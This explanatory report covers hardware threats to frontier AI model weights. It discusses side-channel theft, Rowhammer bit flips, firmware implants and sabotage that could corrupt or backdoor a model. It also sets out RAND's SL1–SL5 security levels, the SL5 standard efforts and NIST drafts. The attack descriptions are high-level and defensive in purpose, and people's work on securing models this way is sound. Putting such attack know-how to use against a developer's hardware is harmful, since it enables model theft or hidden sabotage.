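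An attacker with an implant also has much less need to know the weights, because the implant sits where the arithmetic happens and can corrupt whatever passes through. The attacker could make a training run fail or a deployed model unreliable without knowledge of the model, but would still need that knowledge to plant a specific hidden behavior.

### Who would want theft, and who would want sabotage?

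A company behind its rivals would gain from stealing a model but little from breaking one, and it would face lawsuits or prosecution for either. Criminals could sell stolen weights or demand money to stop crashing a developer's servers. Anyone who just wants a model without refusals has no good reason to attack someone else's GPU, since they can download an open model and retrain it.

States have reasons to steal models and to sabotage them. A state that is far behind would benefit most from theft, while one that is slightly ahead, or at war, might care more about slowing a rival down. Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear program, was sabotage. A state might also want a backdoor in a model that another country's military or government relies on. A backdoor would be far more valuable than making the model fail, but it requires precise control, which is difficult when the attacker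 doesn't know the weights.

A thief wants to go unnoticed and can use the stolen model for as long as it stays competitive. Effective sabotage eventually becomes visible, and the victim may retaliate if it identifies the culprit. Hardware sabotage therefore makes most sense for a well-resourced state that can pass off the damage as ordinary failures, or one that no longer cares about being caught.

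### How close is this to data center accelerators?

In experiments, attacks that read or change weights from outside the chip's normal software have been more successful at damaging models than at stealing them. Researchers have altered the behavior of working language models with up to 13 billion weights on a real GPU, while the published power and electromagnetic attacks on GPUs have recovered fewer than 10,000 weights.

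All the published Rowhammer attacks that succeeded on GPU memory targeted GDDR6 cards, and the few tests on cards with HBM caused no bit flips. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports that a related kind of disturbance flipped bits in four HBM2 chips. In those laboratory tests, the chips went without a refresh for one to four seconds, far longer than in normal use, so the result is evidence of a physical weakness, not of a working attack.

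The attacker also has to run a program on the machine that holds the model. *GPUHammer* notes that its attack fails if Nvidia's software gives each customer separate memory banks or a whole GPU. A frontier developer that keeps outsiders off its accelerators gets the same protection.

The host processor's memory may be the weaker point. Lin, Qu and colleagues cite Rowhammer attacks that got past error correction on DDR4 servers and on DDR5, the type in current servers. Combining one of these with JITterFlip's approach could disrupt a model on an HBM accelerator without attacking the HBM itself. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on an AI server, and the attacker would still need to run code on the host.

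For a frontier developer, malicious firmware and altered components deserve more concern than bit flips. They can affect any accelerator, whatever its memory type, they persist after a reload, and they work on machines that no outsider can log in to. The public evidence for them consists of known weaknesses in management controllers and warnings about suppliers. There is no confirmed case of anyone sabotaging a frontier model this way.

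## How do security frameworks rank hardware side channels?

Security frameworks for AI generally treat hardware side channels as a problem for developers who expect attacks by states. Several build on the five security levels that RAND defined in 2024. Each level, SL1 to SL5, lists the defenses a developer needs against the attacker category of the same number. Defenses aimed at a chip's emissions start at SL4, well after strong passwords, software updates and controls on insiders.

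### From expert opinion to security levels

RAND's feasibility scores represent the rough probability that a single operation will succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. RAND generally assigns a defense against an attack to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack.

RAND scores bribery, for example, at 1 for amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2), 4 for criminals and standard state operations (OC3 and OC4), and 5 for top-priority state operations (OC5), so its insider threat program starts at SL3. Sending a loyal candidate to apply for a job scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 for OC4. The strictest staff vetting, modeled on the US program for people who handle nuclear weapons, starts at SL4.

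Defenses against emissions also start at SL4, so RAND evidently thinks that mainly states would use such attacks. But a defense's level only roughly reflects the scores behind it, because RAND also revised the levels in repeated consultations with experts.

A low-scoring attack can still be dangerous because, as RAND points out, the overall risk rises with the number of attempts. An attack with a 15% chance of success scores 1, but five independent attempts have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

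The scores are also least informative where experts disagree, as they did about side channels. RAND describes each score as a rough center of the views it heard, so if half the experts thought an attack almost certain to work and half thought it hopeless, the score would be about 3, which none of them would have chosen. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND discarded claims that an attack was infeasible when known cases proved otherwise, but this does little to settle a dispute about side channels because states rarely reveal such operations.

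Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said in a 2024 podcast interview (80,000 Hours, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*) that some of the experts thought standard industry practice was enough to stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would stop them. Nevo thought known breaches refuted the first view, and he found the second somewhat exaggerated because states have failed to get some of the secrets they wanted.

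### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. The table gives a selection of the measures.

| Level | Main defenses | Defenses that help against side channels |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, encryption of the weights where practical | None in particular |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews | Guarded data centers |
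| SL3 | Interfaces that make copying hard, two-person approval of sensitive code, employee screening | Machines not shared with other organizations, monthly sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, audited hardware, a security team of about 100 | A separate room, a ban on digital devices nearby, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Isolated networks, armed guards, nobody working alone | Protection equivalent to that for top secret US intelligence, noise and time delays on external connections, constant inference time, weekly inspections |

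RAND starts to deal with insiders at SL3, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a developer at SL2. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months.

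Two other SL3 measures help against side channels, although RAND doesn't present them as side-channel defenses. Dedicated machines keep strangers from running programs on the same chip as the model. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that sharing servers is a huge source of potential leaks in cloud computing. Monthly sweeps might find a hidden antenna or recorder, but an attack like BarraCUDA, which involved ten days of recording, could start and finish between sweeps.

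RAND's first explicit protection against TEMPEST comes at SL4, and it covers only the simplest attacks. Machines that hold the weights can't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space. This rules out any cloud service that doesn't give the developer's hardware at least a separate room. It would also keep another customer from putting an antenna in the next rack, about the distance at which *Kraken* detected a signal from a gaming card.

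A separate room is a modest demand compared with some other SL4 measures. RAND suggests limiting all the data that leaves a protected site to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that comes to 100 gigabytes a year:

*800 billion bits ÷ 31.6 million seconds ≈ 25,000 bits per second*

At 4 bytes per token, this is enough for about 800 tokens per second. The cluster in the earlier example generated 100,000 tokens per second, so the developer would have to split it into about 125 separate sites, each with its own copy of the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

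### The weak point in SL4

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the best next step for protecting weights, and RAND includes it at SL4. RAND says the hardware should create the encryption key itself, never release it, run only audited code that can't output the weights, and withstand physical attacks. In 2024, confidential computing on GPUs did not withstand physical attacks.

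The TEE.fail attack on server memory showed that the last condition remains a problem, so a developer can use confidential computing today and still fall short of what RAND describes.

This also makes the experts' opinions harder to reconcile than they look. Someone can reasonably doubt that an attacker will ever read a trillion weights with an antenna and still need hardware that protects a 256-bit key. RAND considers keys the more promising target, but its SL4 benchmark doesn't require full shielding even for the machines that handle them. That seems too lenient, since OC4 attackers include specialists in physical operations. There are far fewer machines that handle keys than accelerators, and shielding them would cost much less than shielding a whole data center.

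### What changes at SL5

RAND lists noise and time delays as advanced measures against side channels at SL5. They apply to the protected site's external connections, where they make it harder to infer anything from the timing of messages or to hide stolen data in ordinary traffic. They don't weaken the radio waves a chip emits. RAND relies instead on protection equivalent to what the US government requires for top secret intelligence, and refers developers to the government's specifications for secure rooms.

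Constant inference time means that the time a model takes to answer doesn't depend on the values of its weights. Ordinary matrix multiplication comes close to this. Mixture-of-experts models may not, because the weights determine which experts process each token, and a heavily used expert can take longer. A developer that wanted constant timing might have to make every request take as long as the slowest possible one.

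Weekly inspections are better suited to catching physical attacks. Inspectors check every device on the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables, and a ten-day recording would not fit between two weekly visits. But an attacker who needs only a few hours to get a key might still finish between visits. The inspections would also be hard to do at the scale of a frontier cluster, which has hundreds of thousands of chips, according to IAPS. Because taking racks apart can ruin them, inspectors could look inside only a small sample each week.

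RAND offers a more radical alternative, based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. A version for AI would hold the model's weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but nobody, including the developer's administrators, could copy the weights out. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left basic questions open, such as how to synchronize weights between accelerators during training. If someone built one, physical attacks on the module would be among the few remaining ways to steal a model, so its designers would have to plan for side channels from the start.

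RAND also calls for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. The count can overstate protection against side channels, because an attacker with an antenna bypasses passwords, access rules and network limits all at once, and only the physical layers still help.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products. Its experts disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels, and some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker. If those experts are right, developers don't need defenses aimed specifically at emissions.

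### Why shielding comes earlier for smaller secrets

RAND's follow-up report, published in July 2026, applies the same approach to algorithmic insights, the unpublished methods that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put radio shielding, masking noise and monitoring for radio leaks at level 4, while the report on weights doesn't require full protection from TEMPEST until level 5.

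The difference makes sense because even a very slow leak can reveal a training method, whereas the weights are so large that they are much harder to steal this way. A slow leak can also reveal encryption keys, which is another reason to shield the machines that handle them at SL4.

The follow-up also helps explain why experts disagree. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether side-channel defenses and shielded facilities were necessary or worth the cost. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered such measures essential for defending against states.

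Either group could be misjudging the threat. Cybersecurity specialists mostly see attacks that somebody has discovered and reported, and a well-run side-channel operation may never be discovered. Intelligence specialists may know of secret cases, but they are used to protecting messages and keys, which are far smaller than a model. History gives some support to the intelligence specialists' view. Nevo notes that the first unclassified paper on side channels appeared in 1985, about four decades after governments learned of them. But even an attacker with a long secret lead in measurement would still have to recover trillions of numbers.

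### Starting with buildings and chips

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has a task force working toward SL5. According to the institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has about 50 participants from AI labs, chip suppliers, data center operators and the national security community. It wants US labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It thinks that without such an effort, AI will probably start to automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

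Thiergart and colleagues begin their draft SL5 standard, published in May 2026, with the requirements that take years to meet, such as construction, hardware procurement and building up specialist staff, because nobody can build a shielded facility or design a new accelerator in six months. They argue that labs must start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. They also expect that private companies may need government help to meet some of the requirements.

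Only chip makers can supply the tamper-detecting accelerators that the draft calls for. The draft doesn't specify how strong the rack shielding must be, which matters greatly for the building's design because going from 40 to 100 decibels requires much more care with every pipe, vent and cable. Too little shielding may force a rebuild, while too much may make the site needlessly expensive and hard to cool. Measuring how strongly a working rack radiates would be a relatively cheap way to narrow down how much shielding is needed.

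### What other standards leave out

General security standards contain little about emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed widely used ones, including NIST's main catalog of security controls and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. It lists weak control of emissions as only one of the gaps, and its main near-term recommendations are for other measures, such as securing the places where labs store checkpoints and isolating the networks that administrators use to manage servers. Protecting checkpoints first is sensible because each one is a complete, portable copy of the model.

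NIST is working on more specific guidance after the US government's AI Action Plan called for new standards for high-security AI data centers. In the July 2026 draft, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning how people access and manage the system and how it processes and stores data. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative.

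Those exclusions leave out most of the practical defenses against someone with a probe or antenna, including shielding, distance, guards and searches for hidden devices. They also leave out the threat of a bribed technician. The draft does cover threats to firmware, which Guo and Tomlinson rank among the most significant. NIST took comments until September 25, 2026, and plans to base later guidelines on the analysis, so any official US ranking of physical side channels for AI data centers will probably have to wait for the work on buildings and staff.

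AI companies' safety policies tie security measures to how dangerous a model is and often specify which attackers the measures should stop. RAND cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies as examples and found in 2024 that such policies didn't yet include concrete plans for security measures.

RAND's levels help to interpret this kind of commitment. A developer that promises to stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees is aiming for roughly SL3, and it could keep that promise without addressing its chips' emissions. Stopping leading cyber powers would require at least SL4, which includes a separate room and confidential computing. Stopping those powers' top-priority operations would require government-grade protection against TEMPEST. A policy that excludes states from its scope can omit side channels and still be consistent with RAND's ranking.

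### Fix access first, or harden chips now?

People disagree about which threats developers should address first. One view is that software, access and insiders should come before hardware side channels. RAND generally recommends putting mature versions of one security level's measures in place before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply with each level.

Much basic security work remains. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. The tools for training models depend on large collections of outside code, and the documentation for some of them warns against using them where security matters. Chip makers usually don't have their GPU firmware audited. Nevo also said that the most important attack to defend against is the one a developer is least prepared for. At most companies, that is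 unlikely to be a side-channel attack using an antenna, though it could be at a lab that has fixed everything else.

IAPS, by contrast, argues for funding work on hardware now. It prioritizes threats that are unique to AI hardware, require state-level capabilities, or fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers. It lists side channels among the neglected threats. It says AI chips are probably poorly defended, and that outside researchers have trouble checking because the designs are secret. It also expects private companies to underinvest, since a theft would harm national security and other companies as well as the victim.

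IAPS therefore wants governments to pay for research on hardening AI chips against side channels, for instance through new programs at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its strongest argument for acting now is that companies are building data centers at an unprecedented rate, and adding protection during design is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it. That applies even more to chips, which a lab can't patch like software.

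A neglected threat isn't necessarily a serious one, however. If reading weights from emissions is hopeless, hardening chips against that attack doesn't make the weights safer. The case for hardening is strongest for protecting encryption keys, which are IAPS's own example of what a side channel can reveal. It is also strong for the hardware behind attestation, where a successful attack can defeat confidential computing on many machines at once.

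Much of the two programs can go ahead at the same time because different people would carry them out. A lab's security team can restrict who copies the weights this month while chip designers work on a product for 2029, and government research money wouldn't come out of the lab's security budget. For this reason, RAND makes an exception to its own advice and says that a developer that has to climb several levels within a few years should start early on the advanced measures that take longest. The two camps also overlap, since Asher Brass Gershovich coauthored both the IAPS report and RAND's follow-up on algorithmic insights.

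Side-channel defenses and access controls compete when they need the same specialists or when a defense slows down the chips. They also compete in existing data centers, where adding shielding means interrupting work and rerouting cables and cooling. A lab where hundreds of employees can still copy the weights should restrict that access before spending money on such a retrofit. At a site still being designed, a separate room and space for shielding cost little, and the parts for an enclosure like MIRI's are cheap compared with the racks inside. A developer can therefore reasonably plan for shielding there before it has finished fixing its access controls.
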